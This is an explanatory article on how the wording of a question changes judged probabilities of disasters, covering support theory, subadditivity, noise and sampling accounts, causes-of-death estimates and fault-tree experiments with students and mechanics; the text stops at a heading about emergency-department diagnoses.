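# How describing a disaster in more detail changes its judged probability

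## Probability rules, support theory and three ways of adding detail

The judged probability of a disaster is the figure a person gives when asked how likely it is. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that this figure changes with the wording of the question. People usually judge a disaster more probable when the question lists the ways it could happen, or when they rate each way separately and a researcher adds up the answers, than when the question gives only a short general description. Psychologists call these results unpacking effects and subadditivity, and the best-known explanation of them is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. A plausible story of how a disaster would unfold can also raise its judged probability, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

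These results come from different ways of changing the question, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. They should therefore not be treated as a single effect in which more detail raises the judged probability.

### One hazard in four wordings

Suppose a power company wants to know how likely its city is to lose electricity for more than a day next winter. It could ask in any of these ways:

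| | What people read | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| Packed description | "a blackout of more than a day next winter" | one probability |
| Unpacking | "a blackout of more than a day next winter, whose main cause is a storm, worn-out equipment, sabotage or anything else" | one probability |
| Splitting | four separate questions, one for each main cause, with "anything else" as the fourth | four probabilities, which the company adds |
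| Added detail | "a storm brings down the northern transmission line next winter, and the city has a blackout of more than a day" | one probability |

A packed description names an event, such as a blackout, only in general terms. Unpacking lists some of its subcases plus a residual category, "anything else", but people still give one probability for the whole event. Without the residual category, the list would leave out blackouts that the packed description covers. In splitting, people see the same list but give a probability for each item. Adding detail joins a circumstance to the event with "and", which narrows the event. If the detail specifies another cause, for example, blackouts from worn-out equipment no longer count.

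A single question from the splitting row can easily be mistaken for added detail, since "a blackout whose main cause is a storm" is also narrower than "a blackout". The difference is in how the company uses the answer. In splitting, it collects a rating for every cause and compares the sum with the rating for the whole. With added detail, it compares the rating for one narrow event with the rating for the broad event that contains it.

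### The rules that the answers can break

The packed question and the unpacked one cover exactly the same blackouts, so they ought to get the same number. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, give this principle its two usual names, description invariance and extensionality. (The extension of a description is the set of cases it covers.)

The relevant rule for splitting is additivity. If the parts exclude one another and together make up the whole, their probabilities must sum to the probability of the whole. The words "main cause" in the table make the parts exclude one another. If the company had asked only whether a storm or sabotage would play some role, a single blackout could count under both, and a sum larger than the probability of the whole would not be a mistake.

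Added detail can break the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" is never more probable than "B". Every blackout either comes with a fallen northern line or comes without one, so

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not-A and B).

The last term cannot be negative, and therefore P(A and B) cannot exceed P(B). One well-known violation involves a flood that an earthquake causes.

These rules test whether judgments are consistent, and the company cannot work out the right number from them. If one group of residents gives the packed blackout 4% and a similar group gives the unpacked one 9%, at least one group is wrong, but it may well be the group that read the short description, perhaps because they forgot about sabotage. The probability rules give no reason to trust the packed answer more, though people often talk as if the detail had distorted an accurate judgment. With added detail, the rules also fix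 the order of the two figures, since the storm story cannot be more probable than a blackout of any kind. Even then, if a person gives 6% to the storm story and 4% to any blackout, either figure may be the wrong one.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call "hypotheses", whereas most theories of subjective probability attach them to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore have different judged probabilities.

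A question in this theory has two sides. The focal hypothesis is the possibility that the person is rating, and the alternative hypothesis is the description of what happens if it is false. A person musters some strength of evidence for each, which is that description's support, s. The judged probability that A holds rather than B is A's share of the total:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Tversky and Koehler wrote in 1994 that support can rest on recorded frequencies, arguments or rules of thumb, in a passage Narens quotes in *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*. In one of their examples, an oil spill along the eastern coast before the end of next year, support may come only from how easily similar accidents come to mind, a rule of thumb psychologists call availability. Another rule of thumb is representativeness, or resemblance to a stereotype. For example,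 Bill seems likely to be an accountant because he is like one.

If people rate A against B, and then B against A, the formula gives s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) and s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)). These sum to 1 whatever the supports are, so a person's two answers can sum to 1 even if both are far from correct.

Three possibilities behave differently. Say that A, B and C exclude one another, that one of them must be true, and that people rate each on its own. The alternative to A is now "not A", which is a packed description: it covers B and C without naming either. If "not A" had as much support as B and C have separately, A would get exactly its share of the whole, so would the others, and the total would again be 1. In support theory, however, a packed description usually has less support than its parts have between them. The denominator shrinks and A gets more than its share. The same thing happens to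 B when people rate B, and to C, and the total climbs above 1. This is subadditivity: the judged probability of a whole is smaller than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts. (The reverse, a whole larger than its summed parts, is superadditivity.)

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, measured the loss with a weight w between 0 and 1, the fraction of the parts' support that remains when they are combined into "not A". If four possibilities have equal support and w is 0.5, the formula gives each a judged probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40%, so the four add up to 160%.

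Their first experiment tested the prediction on 115 Stanford students and staff. The participants read about students at a large university who all majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each student, they learned one course the student had taken and rated the probability of one major. Every participant rated all 16 pairings of four courses with the four majors. Although the instructions pointed out that a 35% chance of a given major meant a 65% chance of some other major, only 7 of the 115 participants gave the four majors probabilities that totaled 1 or less.

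Professionals produce such totals too. Narens describes work in which Fox, Rogers and Tversky asked option traders to judge where the price of Microsoft stock would close on a future date. The traders' probabilities summed to about 0.98 when the possible prices were split into two ranges, and to about 1.50 when they were split into four. Narens also describes a survey of 200 practising attorneys that Fox and Birke made in November 1997, about Paula Jones's sexual harassment suit against President Clinton. Each attorney judged the probability of one possible outcome. The median was 20% for a judicial verdict and 75% for any other outcome, a total of 95%. Other attorneys judged the specific ways the case could end without a verdict. They gave settlement 85%, dismissal 25%, withdrawal of the claim 19% and a legislative grant of immunity 0%, which brings the total to 149% when the 20% for a verdict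 is included.

Brenner and Koehler (1999) argue in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that packing matters, because a simple bias towards whatever possibility the question presents would also appear when people rate one named possibility against another. The judged probabilities in those pairs typically sum to 1, and the total exceeds 1 only when the competitors are combined into "not A".

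The two judged probabilities in a pair typically add up to 1, but not always. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues reported two-way totals both above and below 1, and they proposed a different equation to allow for this. If they are right, the 1994 formula is an approximation, and a total modestly above 1 does not by itself show that packing was responsible. The results for the traders and the attorneys would be harder to explain this way, because in both cases the two-way total was close to 1 and the total rose by half or more when there were more parts.

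### The 1997 revision

In the 1994 version of the theory, listing the parts did all the work. Tversky and Koehler assumed that "A1 or A2" has exactly as much support as A1 and A2 have when people consider them separately. Once a question had named the causes of a blackout, then, rating them one by one should have added no further support. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky found cases in which it did, and in 1997 they replaced the equality with a chain. If A is a packed description of an event, and A1 and A2 are parts that exclude one another and together make up A, then

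s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

The left-hand inequality covers unpacking, in which naming the parts raises support or leaves it unchanged. The right-hand inequality covers splitting, in which parts that people consider separately have at least as much total support as the same parts in a single list.

Suppose, as an invented example, that "a blackout" has a support of 2 and "no blackout" a support of 98. The judged probability of a blackout is then 2/100, or 2%. Suppose also that listing storms, worn-out equipment, sabotage and anything else as causes in the question raises the support for a blackout to 3, while "no blackout" stays at 98. The judged probability becomes 3/101, just under 3%. If people instead rate the four causes separately, and each has a support of 1 against 99 for "no blackout from this cause", each cause gets 1% and the sum is 4%.

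A rise from 2% to 3% increases the disaster's judged probability by half, and a company that budgets in proportion to risk would spend 50% more on it. Unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the focal hypothesis, as Tversky and Koehler confirmed in their experiments. If listing the ways a winter could pass without a blackout raised the support for that alternative from 98 to 147, the judged probability of a blackout would fall from 2% to about 1.3%. It is hard to imagine what would go on that list, because "nothing happens" does not divide readily into causes as "a blackout" does. In questions about disasters, the extra detail therefore tends to describe the disaster rather than the alternative.

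Narens judges the right-hand inequality in the chain, and the overall gap between a packed description and its summed parts, to be sizeable and robust. He says there is much weaker evidence that naming the parts raises support by itself. The studies of traders and attorneys show the effect of splitting, but they don't show that a question with a longer list of causes would have drawn a higher single answer.

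Rottenstreich and Tversky did report unpacking proper. In one of their studies, as described by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, people read a short account of a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability that it would end in an acquittal or a hung jury (one that cannot agree). The two wordings cover the same outcomes, but the group given the longer wording gave a higher median probability. In later experiments, however, people gave lower probabilities to the longer description when it named untypical and unlikely examples. These results cast some doubt on the left-hand inequality as a general law.

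Both inequalities compare descriptions of a single event, so neither covers added detail. "A storm brings down the line and the city has a blackout" is a different event from "a blackout". The formula still allows the error, because support can come from a good fit or from an example that comes to mind easily, and a specific story may have more of this support than the bare event does.

### Forgotten possibilities and neglected ones

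Support theorists offer two reasons why naming the parts of an event should raise its support. The list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, such as a hung jury. Or people may already know about a possibility but give it more weight when they see it written down.

The experiment with college majors helps us choose between these explanations. Koehler and colleagues told every participant what the only four possible majors were, but the totals still exceeded 1. Forgetting can't fully explain this unless participants forgot the list within a few minutes. Koehler and colleagues suggest that people form one overall impression of "not economics" instead of considering each of the other majors separately.

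They add that this neglect should be worse when the focal hypothesis is strong. Brenner and Koehler illustrate the idea with an election. People asked about a popular incumbent may think of reasons he could lose that give little support to any particular challenger. People asked about a hopeless outsider are more likely to consider the individual rivals who could beat him. If so, evidence that makes every possibility look more likely should raise the total of the judged probabilities, and it did. Courses that suited all four majors, such as statistics, yielded higher totals than French literature or modern physics. In another experiment, people read about a murder with five suspects, and the five probabilities of guilt added up to more when the story incriminated all of them more heavily. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. It cannot happen in ordinary probability theory,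 where raising one suspect's probability must lower another's.

There is also some evidence for reminding. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked participants how likely a randomly chosen Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Other participants read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Pilot studies had matched the two lists for how typical the cities were and how much support they carried, so the answers should have been similar if naming a city only gave that city more weight. Across four experiments with 1,115 people, participants gave higher probabilities overall to descriptions with diverse examples. The researchers favour the explanation that diverse examples remind people of unlisted cities, as when Helsinki reminds them of Stockholm and Marseilles of Genoa, whereas Budapest only reminds them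 of Warsaw, which is already on the list. In another small pilot, a third group saw no examples, and its average fell between those of the other two groups. The pilot had only 86 participants, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that listing similar examples can narrow people's view of an event.

### Why different people see different wordings

Most tests of unpacking use a between-subjects comparison, in which different people see different wordings. Someone who saw both "a blackout" and "a blackout from a storm, worn-out equipment, sabotage or anything else" could notice that they describe the same event and give both the same probability. That would show that the person understands the rule, but not how the longer wording affects someone who sees it alone, which is how people encounter most questions about risk. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a reliable difference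 between their answers comes from the wording.

The drawback of having different people judge each description is that no individual has contradicted himself. The median probability was 85% among attorneys who judged a settlement and 75% among those who judged any outcome other than a verdict, although a settlement is one such outcome. Perhaps no attorney would have defended both figures.

For a difference between groups to violate the rule, both groups must also have understood the question to be about the same event. Someone who reads "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" may reasonably think the question is about Eastern Europe, in which case a lower answer would be correct. Hadjichristidis and colleagues addressed this by spelling out the alternative in the question ("as opposed to not travelling to any European city") and by asking people, in a separate experiment, which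 places the category covered.

Some researchers ask each person for every judgment but disguise how the questions are related. Koehler and colleagues gave each participant all sixteen combinations of course and major. They scattered the related questions and changed the student's first name from one major to the next, so it was not obvious which four probabilities should add up to 100%. Each of the 108 people whose totals exceeded 100% had supplied all the probabilities in those totals.

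## Causes of death and why the parts exceed the whole

Tversky and Koehler's best-known example of subadditivity is about causes of death. In the figures usually quoted from *Support Theory*, people who judged the probability that a death was from "natural causes" put it at 58% on average. When people judged the natural causes one at a time, they gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes. These add up to 73%, 15 points more than the whole. The two figures should have matched, because the "other" category makes the list complete and a death has only one main cause. Support theory attributes the gap to packing, meaning that the general phrase brings less evidence to mind than the separate causes do.

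The 73% is much closer to the truth than the 58%. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) lists American death rates for 41 causes. In a population of 205 million, disease killed about 1,740,000 people a year, accidents 113,000, suicide 25,000 and homicide 19,000, so disease accounted for about 92% of the deaths in those four categories. Tversky and Koehler published their study 16 years later, but the packed answer of 58% would be more accurate only if disease's share had fallen below 66% by then.

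Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people underrated disease when estimating numbers of deaths instead of probabilities. They recruited 74 people through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper, telling 40 that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Everyone then estimated the yearly deaths from the 40 remaining causes. Both groups judged accidents to be about as deadly as all diseases together, although disease killed 15 times as many people.

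Their list included some wholes along with their parts. The first group's typical estimates (geometric means) for heart disease, cancer and stroke add up to about 84,000 deaths, slightly more than the group's 81,000 for all disease. The second group's estimates for the same three causes add up to 70,000, well below its 98,000 for all disease. The first group's excess is weak evidence of subadditivity, partly because geometric means do not add up as ordinary averages do. But the participants saw all the causes on one sheet, and the researchers encouraged them to change inconsistent answers, which should have made it easier to keep the parts below the whole.

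### Naming the causes and rating them

The natural-causes experiment compares a packed description with separate ratings. It has no condition in which people give one probability of death from "cancer, heart attack or some other natural cause", so we can't tell how much of the 15-point difference comes from naming the causes and how much from rating them separately.

Suppose a third group had read the list of causes and given a single estimate for all of them, averaging 65%. Naming the causes would have added 7 points, and rating them separately another 8. If the third group had averaged 58%, the whole gap would have come from rating the causes separately. Rottenstreich and Tversky tested the two steps separately in 1997 and found that each could raise the judged probability.

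They suggested that a process called anchoring and adjustment could explain why rating the causes separately raised the total. A person who has to give one figure for a list may start from the figure for one item and then raise it too little to allow for the others. Someone who starts from 33% for "other natural causes" might stop at 65% after allowing for cancer and heart attacks, even though their separate answers would add up to 73%. In the Oregon study, the group that started from 50,000 traffic deaths gave higher estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes, and Lichtenstein and colleagues thought anchoring might be the reason.

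Anchoring and packing are both claims about how people treat evidence. Several psychologists have since argued that the parts could exceed the whole even if people treated the evidence correctly, as long as something pulled each answer towards the middle of the scale.

### Misread memories

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people estimate a probability by counting. To judge how likely a death is to be from cancer, a person goes through the deaths they remember and works out what fraction were from cancer. The method is sound, but the person misreads each memory with probability d, either counting a cancer death as something else or counting another death as cancer.

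These errors do not cancel. If cancer deaths are a minority of the deaths in memory, there are more chances to count another death as cancer than to miss a cancer death, so the estimate is too high on average. If P is the fraction the person would report without errors, then

mean estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

To see the effect on the natural-causes figures, suppose someone remembers 100 deaths, of which 12 were from cancer, 17 from heart attack, 30 from other natural causes and 41 from unnatural causes, and suppose d is 7.5%.

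| Cause | Deaths in memory | Counted correctly | Counted by mistake | Mean estimate | Figure in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 12 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 17.7% | 18% |
| Heart attack | 17 | 15.7 | 6.2 | 22.0% | 22% |
| Other natural causes | 30 | 27.8 | 5.3 | 33.0% | 33% |
| Sum of the three | 59 | | | 72.7% | 73% |
| "Natural causes" | 59 | 54.6 | 3.1 | 57.7% | 58% |

The parts pick up about 18 mistaken deaths between them, because a person who rates three causes goes through the memories three times. A person who rates "natural causes" goes through them once and picks up about 3. (Both methods miss the same 4 or so deaths that they should have counted, so the whole gap comes from the mistaken ones.)

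In general, if an event has n parts that exclude one another and together make it up, then

sum of the parts = (1 − 2d)P + nd

whole = (1 − 2d)P + d

difference = (n − 1)d

With three parts, the gap is 2d, so a gap of 15 points means d is 7.5%. Each further part should widen the gap by 7.5 points.

The same formula explains why the mean estimates for two complementary events sum to 1. If "natural causes" has probability P and "unnatural causes" has probability 1 − P, their mean estimates are (1 − 2d)P + d and (1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d. These add up to (1 − 2d) + 2d, which is 1 for any d, because misreading raises the smaller estimate by as much as it lowers the larger one.

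This finding favors neither theory. Costello and Watts count it as an advantage over support theory, which they say needed a separate rule for complements, but in the support formula the two answers are shares of the same total and so add up to 1 automatically.

The close match in the table is not evidence for the noise account either, because the account fits four figures with four freely chosen numbers (the three counts in memory and d). A real test has to use the same d for different questions.

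### Tests with the weather

Costello and Watts ran such a test with questions about Irish weather. In their second experiment, they analysed answers from 66 students about nine pairs of weather conditions. For one pair, the students judged how likely a randomly chosen day was to be cold, windy, cold and windy, cold or windy, cold and not windy, and so on.

Some combinations of these answers split an event into parts. Every cold day is either windy or not, so the probabilities of "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" should add up to the probability of "cold". With two parts, the account predicts an excess of d. Costello and Watts computed four such sums and found average excesses between 22.5 and 26.5 points. "Cold or windy" splits into three parts: cold only, windy only, and both. The account predicts an excess of 2d for this sum, and the observed excess was 48.7 points, about twice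 that for two parts. Support theory allows such excesses but doesn't explain why three parts should produce twice the excess of two.

The errors should cancel in other combinations. Probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to equal zero, and because two terms are added and two subtracted, the noise should average out. In an earlier experiment with 83 participants, the expression came to 0.66 on a scale of 100. In the second experiment it came to −3.90, and a similar expression came to +3.82. Costello and Watts reported the average of the two, −0.01, as a success, but the errors cancelled less exactly in each expression than that average suggests.

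Even a score of exactly zero on this expression would be weaker evidence for sound reasoning than they claim, because someone who answered 50 to every question would get the same score. That person would also show twice as much excess with three parts as with two. The weather results are good evidence that something pulls people's answers towards the middle of the scale by a regular amount, but they don't establish that the cause is misreading, or that people otherwise follow probability theory.

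The weather experiment also puts d at about 25%, more than three times the value that fits the natural-causes figures. With d at 25%, splitting natural causes into three should have produced an excess of 50 points instead of 15. The difference may be due to the descriptions, since "cold and not windy" is easier to confuse with its alternatives than "cancer" is. If so, d depends on the question, and we need to know its value before we can predict how much splitting will raise the judged probability of a disaster.

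### A floor under every estimate

The formula also implies that no mean estimate can be lower than d or higher than 1 − d. If d were 25%, an average of 18% for cancer would be impossible. Even if d were 7.5%, people would on average give a one-in-a-million hazard a probability of 7.5%.

The surveys of professionals described earlier give mixed results. When a list of n items covers every possibility, the account predicts a total of 1 + (n − 2)d. The option traders' total of about 1.50 for four price ranges implies a d of 25%, the same as in the weather experiment. Their total of 0.98 for two ranges is close to the predicted 1.

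The attorneys' answers about the Paula Jones case fit less well. They gave 75% to any outcome other than a verdict, while the four specific outcomes of that kind added up to 129%. An excess of 54 points over four parts requires a d of 18%, so every answer should average between 18% and 82%. Yet the median was 0% for a legislative grant of immunity and 85% for a settlement. (These are medians, but misreading on that scale should have moved the median well above 0% too.)

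Costello and Watts allow for such answers, because they think the counting is automatic but deliberate reasoning occasionally overrides it. Perhaps the attorneys counted nothing because they knew nobody would grant immunity by legislation. The account was built for events like rain, however, and it is less certain to apply to disasters. Many have little or no precedent, so people judging them may also have few instances to count.

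Random variation in people's estimates can explain the effect of added detail as well as that of splitting. A person's estimates for "a blackout" and for "a storm brings down the line and there is a blackout" both vary from one occasion to the next. If the two probabilities are close, the estimate for the storm and blackout together will sometimes be higher by chance, which violates the conjunction rule. This should happen at most half the time. In the two weather experiments, people rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in 49% and 46% of cases.

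Chance variation can't explain why the average for the narrower event would be higher when each group is large, and in a well-known problem about a bank teller, more than 80% of people rated the narrower event as more likely. Costello and Watts attribute that high rate to confusing features of the problem. They later revised their account to allow more misreading for "and" and "or" events than for simple ones. With that change, the average can also be higher for the narrower event. Suppose that, without errors, someone would give a blackout 2% and the storm story 1%, and that d, the rate of misreading, is 5% for the blackout and 8% for the story. The mean estimates are then 6.8% and 8.8%. The story gets the higher estimate only because it is harder to process and both probabilities are low, so it doesn't have to be plausible or vivid.

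In another group of models, people judge a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its components. An average lies between the two numbers, so people would almost always rate the conjunction as more likely than its less likely component, which breaks the conjunction rule. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a later model of probability judgment, objects that people break the rule more often than chance for some pairs of events and less often for others. Averaging models need a further mechanism to produce both patterns.

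### Noise elsewhere and small samples

Martin Hilbert proposed a more general noise account in 2012. As Costello and Watts describe it, a person converts evidence into a memory and the memory into an answer, and noise can enter while the person takes in the evidence, holds it in memory or retrieves it. Hilbert requires only that the correct probability remains the most likely output, that the noise is symmetrical around it, and that two complementary probabilities are equally noisy.

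Noisy conversion can raise small probabilities because they are near the bottom of the scale. An estimate of 5% can fall by at most 5 points but rise by as many as 95, so errors tend to raise it. When a disaster is divided into parts with small probabilities, the estimate for each part rises in this way, and their sum exceeds the estimate for the whole. The estimates for an event and its complement still add up to 1, because equal noise raises an estimate of 5% by as much as it lowers the matching 95%.

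The 15-point gap is compatible with this account, but so is a gap of 5 or 40 points, because Hilbert leaves the amount and form of the noise open. The account is therefore hard to refute with the natural-causes figures. The simpler version with a fixed d is a stronger claim, so the mismatch between 7.5% and 25% counts against it.

The pull towards the middle might not come from errors at all. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, start from the fact that nobody can call up many cases. A person who thinks of ten deaths, none of them a homicide, would be wrong to conclude that homicide never happens. A sensible person corrects for the small sample by mixing in some prior uncertainty. In their model, this amounts to adding a small number β to the count of cases with the event and to the count of cases without it:

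estimate = (cases with the event + β) / (all cases + 2β)

If β is 1, the person with ten remembered deaths gives homicide a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, and would give the same to every other cause that did not come to mind. The correction makes sense for each question on its own, but someone who splits an event into many parts applies it to each one. With ten remembered deaths and a complete list of four causes, the estimates add up to 14/12, or 117%.

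On average this gives the same answers as the misreading formula, with d equal to β / (N + 2β), where N is the number of cases. If β is 1, the 7.5% from the natural-causes figures would correspond to about 11 remembered deaths. Zhu and colleagues estimated a β of 0.27 from how often English speakers use phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful", and with that value the number would be about three. Both numbers are believable for somebody answering in a few seconds. The weather figure of 25% is harder to accept, since a β of 0.27 would mean that people were drawing on about half a case.

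The two models make the same predictions about simple events, so the natural-causes experiment can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as how likely a day is to be frosty if it is icy. Zhu and colleagues tested these in two experiments, and their own model matched the average judgments better. If their model is right, the excess from splitting comes from a correction that makes most individual estimates more accurate, and it should be smaller among people who recall more cases. If the excess comes from unreliable memory instead, d would stay the same however many cases people recalled, so the excess would not shrink.

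### Examples that steer the search

The explanation so far depends on the assumption that the cases that come to mind are a fair sample of what a person knows. Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman dropped that assumption. In their account, a person thinks of possibilities one after another, and the wording of the question affects where they start. If the question names some examples, the person starts from those and tends to think of similar ones next. The starting point would not matter with unlimited time, but people stop after a few possibilities.

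Someone who reads "cancer, heart attack or any other natural cause" starts with two very common causes and quickly thinks of many deaths. If the question instead says "asthma, appendicitis or any other natural cause", the reader starts with much rarer ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues give about 1,900 deaths a year for asthma and 900 for appendicitis, compared with 738,000 for heart disease. That reader may think only of other rare causes, recall few deaths and judge natural causes less likely than if the question had given no examples.

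Dasgupta and colleagues found that people gave lower probabilities when the question included unlikely examples than when it included likely ones, according to *The samplr package*, a paper about software for simulating this kind of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with lawyers. Mentioning tax, corporate and patent lawyers can help people think of lawyers and so raise the judged probability that someone is a lawyer, while mentioning rare specialities can lower it.

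The search may also explain why separate ratings add up to so much. People asked about natural causes have to think of cancer on their own, so they may recall fewer cancer deaths than people asked about cancer directly. A narrow question can even bring more cases to mind than a broader one that includes them. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", or had "n" as the sixth letter. People gave higher estimates for "ing", although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its sixth letter.

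Steering and the small-sample correction can operate together, because steering affects which cases a person finds and the correction affects how the person uses the count. A study that measures only how far the parts exceed the whole will not separate their effects.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The most useful evidence comes from unpacking with different examples, because under both versions of the noise account it makes no difference which causes the question names, provided that the lists are equally hard to process. In the original version, "natural causes" and "cancer, heart attack or any other natural cause" cover the same remembered deaths, so they should get the same average estimate. All 15 points would then come from splitting. The revised version allows more misreading for an "or" event, which would move the estimate towards 50%, so listing the causes would slightly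 lower an estimate of 58% and raise one of 2%.

Dasgupta and colleagues found that the choice of examples affects the judged probability. Neither misreading alone nor a general correction for small samples can explain this. Lists that lower the judged probability were already a problem for the 1997 version of support theory. Steering can explain both increases and decreases, which makes it the best of these explanations for unpacking. However, it is too easy to make it fit the results if researchers decide only afterwards which examples helped the search. In a fair test, they would first measure how readily people think of each example, then predict which list will get the higher probability.

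The enhancement effect points towards support theory. Koehler and colleagues found that judged probabilities for four college majors added up to more when the evidence fitted all four. The majors were the only possibilities, so a fixed d implies a total of 1 + 2d whatever course the student had taken. Costello and Watts could reply that these are conditional probabilities, which their 2012 account does not cover. The Bayesian sampler covers them, but it also predicts a constant total if the number of cases is fixed. To explain the enhancement effect, the sampler's defenders would have to argue that people think of fewer cases when the evidence fits every option, or add some other process.

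*Support Theory* reports that subadditivity is stronger when people judge probabilities, such as how likely one death is to be from cancer, than when they judge frequencies, such as how many of 100 deaths are from cancer. Both questions call on the same memories, so a simple noise account gives no reason for the gap to shrink. An explanation based on reasoning rather than memory is that a count might make it more obvious that the causes have to share a fixed number of deaths.

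In their first weather experiment, Costello and Watts also had one group judge probabilities and another judge how many of 100 days would have each type of weather. They found little difference in how often the two groups broke the rules for "and" and "or". This is compatible with the result in *Support Theory*, because breaking those rules is a different error from giving the parts of an event too large a total. But it suggests that asking for counts does not reliably correct both errors.

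## Accident diagrams, hospital diagnoses and the leftover category

When people's answers must add up to 100%, the parts cannot exceed the whole as they did with causes of death. But people still neglect unnamed possibilities, so they give too small a share to an option such as "all other problems" and too much to the named options. Safety engineers and doctors often work with lists that end in such an option, and psychologists have tested how mechanics and physicians handle them.

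### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The failure the analyst cares about, such as a release of radioactive material, is at the top. Below it are the events that could cause it, and below those are their own causes, down to events simple enough for the analyst to estimate how often they happen. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* traces the idea to Watson, an engineer at Bell Telephone Labs who was working on the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile in the early 1960s.

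Two kinds of junction connect the levels. At an "or" junction, any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, while at an "and" junction, all of them have to happen. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if a pipe breaks or if both the main pump and its backup fail. If each pump has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If the chance of a pipe break is 0.02%, the chance that the reactor loses cooling is just under 0.03%.

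Reactor analysts needed a method like this because they had almost no reactor disasters to count. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that a risk assessment for a new technology has to rest on theoretical analysis of this kind instead of experience, and that someone still has to judge which branches the tree should have. The best-known early assessment was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the probability of a core melt. A review panel, the Lewis Committee, praised the study's advances in 1978 but wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated". According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the Commission issued its own fault tree handbook in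 1981.

A tree can give too low a figure at either kind of junction. If the analyst forgets a branch under an "or", the calculation gives it a probability of zero. Under an "and", multiplying the separate probabilities gives too low a figure when the failures can share a cause. At the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, the control cables of the safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Multiplying five small probabilities would have made that outcome look almost impossible.

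### Removing branches from a diagram

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a branch is missing. They used a tree for a car that will not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused, with the estimates adding up to 100. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

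Removing a branch should not change how often it causes trouble, so its share should move into "all other problems". The table gives the mean percentages for the full tree and for the pruned tree that both students and professional mechanics saw.

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
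| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 10.8 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 24.8 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 2.5 | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| Last four rows together | 46.8 | 14.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

Students who saw the pruned tree gave "all other problems" 14%, when they should have given it about 47%. With the other pruned tree, which lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, students gave it 23% instead of 61%.

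The rise in the leftover category from 7.8% to 14.0% is weak evidence that the students noticed the gap, because the category would have grown even if they had noticed nothing. If we remove the three missing branches from the full tree and scale up the remaining answers to total 100%, "all other problems" comes to 12.8% and the battery to 43.2%. The students' actual answers are very close to these figures, so they seem to have added almost nothing for the missing branches.

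The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, did better than the students. With the same scaling, they would have given "all other problems" 9.7%. They gave it 21.5%, about a third of the way from there to the 44.1% it should have had. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems too harsh, although the size of their advantage is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of pruned trees, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still failed to adjust fully.

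This result is about splitting, in the sense used for causes of death, because the people who saw the full tree gave every branch its own number. Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the tree in ways that come closer to separating the effect of splitting from that of added detail. When they added detail to the branches without asking for more numbers, people's answers changed little. When they presented one branch as two, each with its own number, people gave the two together a larger share than the single branch. These findings agree with the view that separate ratings have a stronger effect than a longer description.

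The students had only divided up a fixed 100 failures, but for a reactor it matters more how likely any failure is. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An incomplete diagram may therefore affect a risk assessment in two ways, because the missing branch adds nothing to the calculated probability and its absence makes readers less worried about the whole system.

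### "None of the above" in the emergency department

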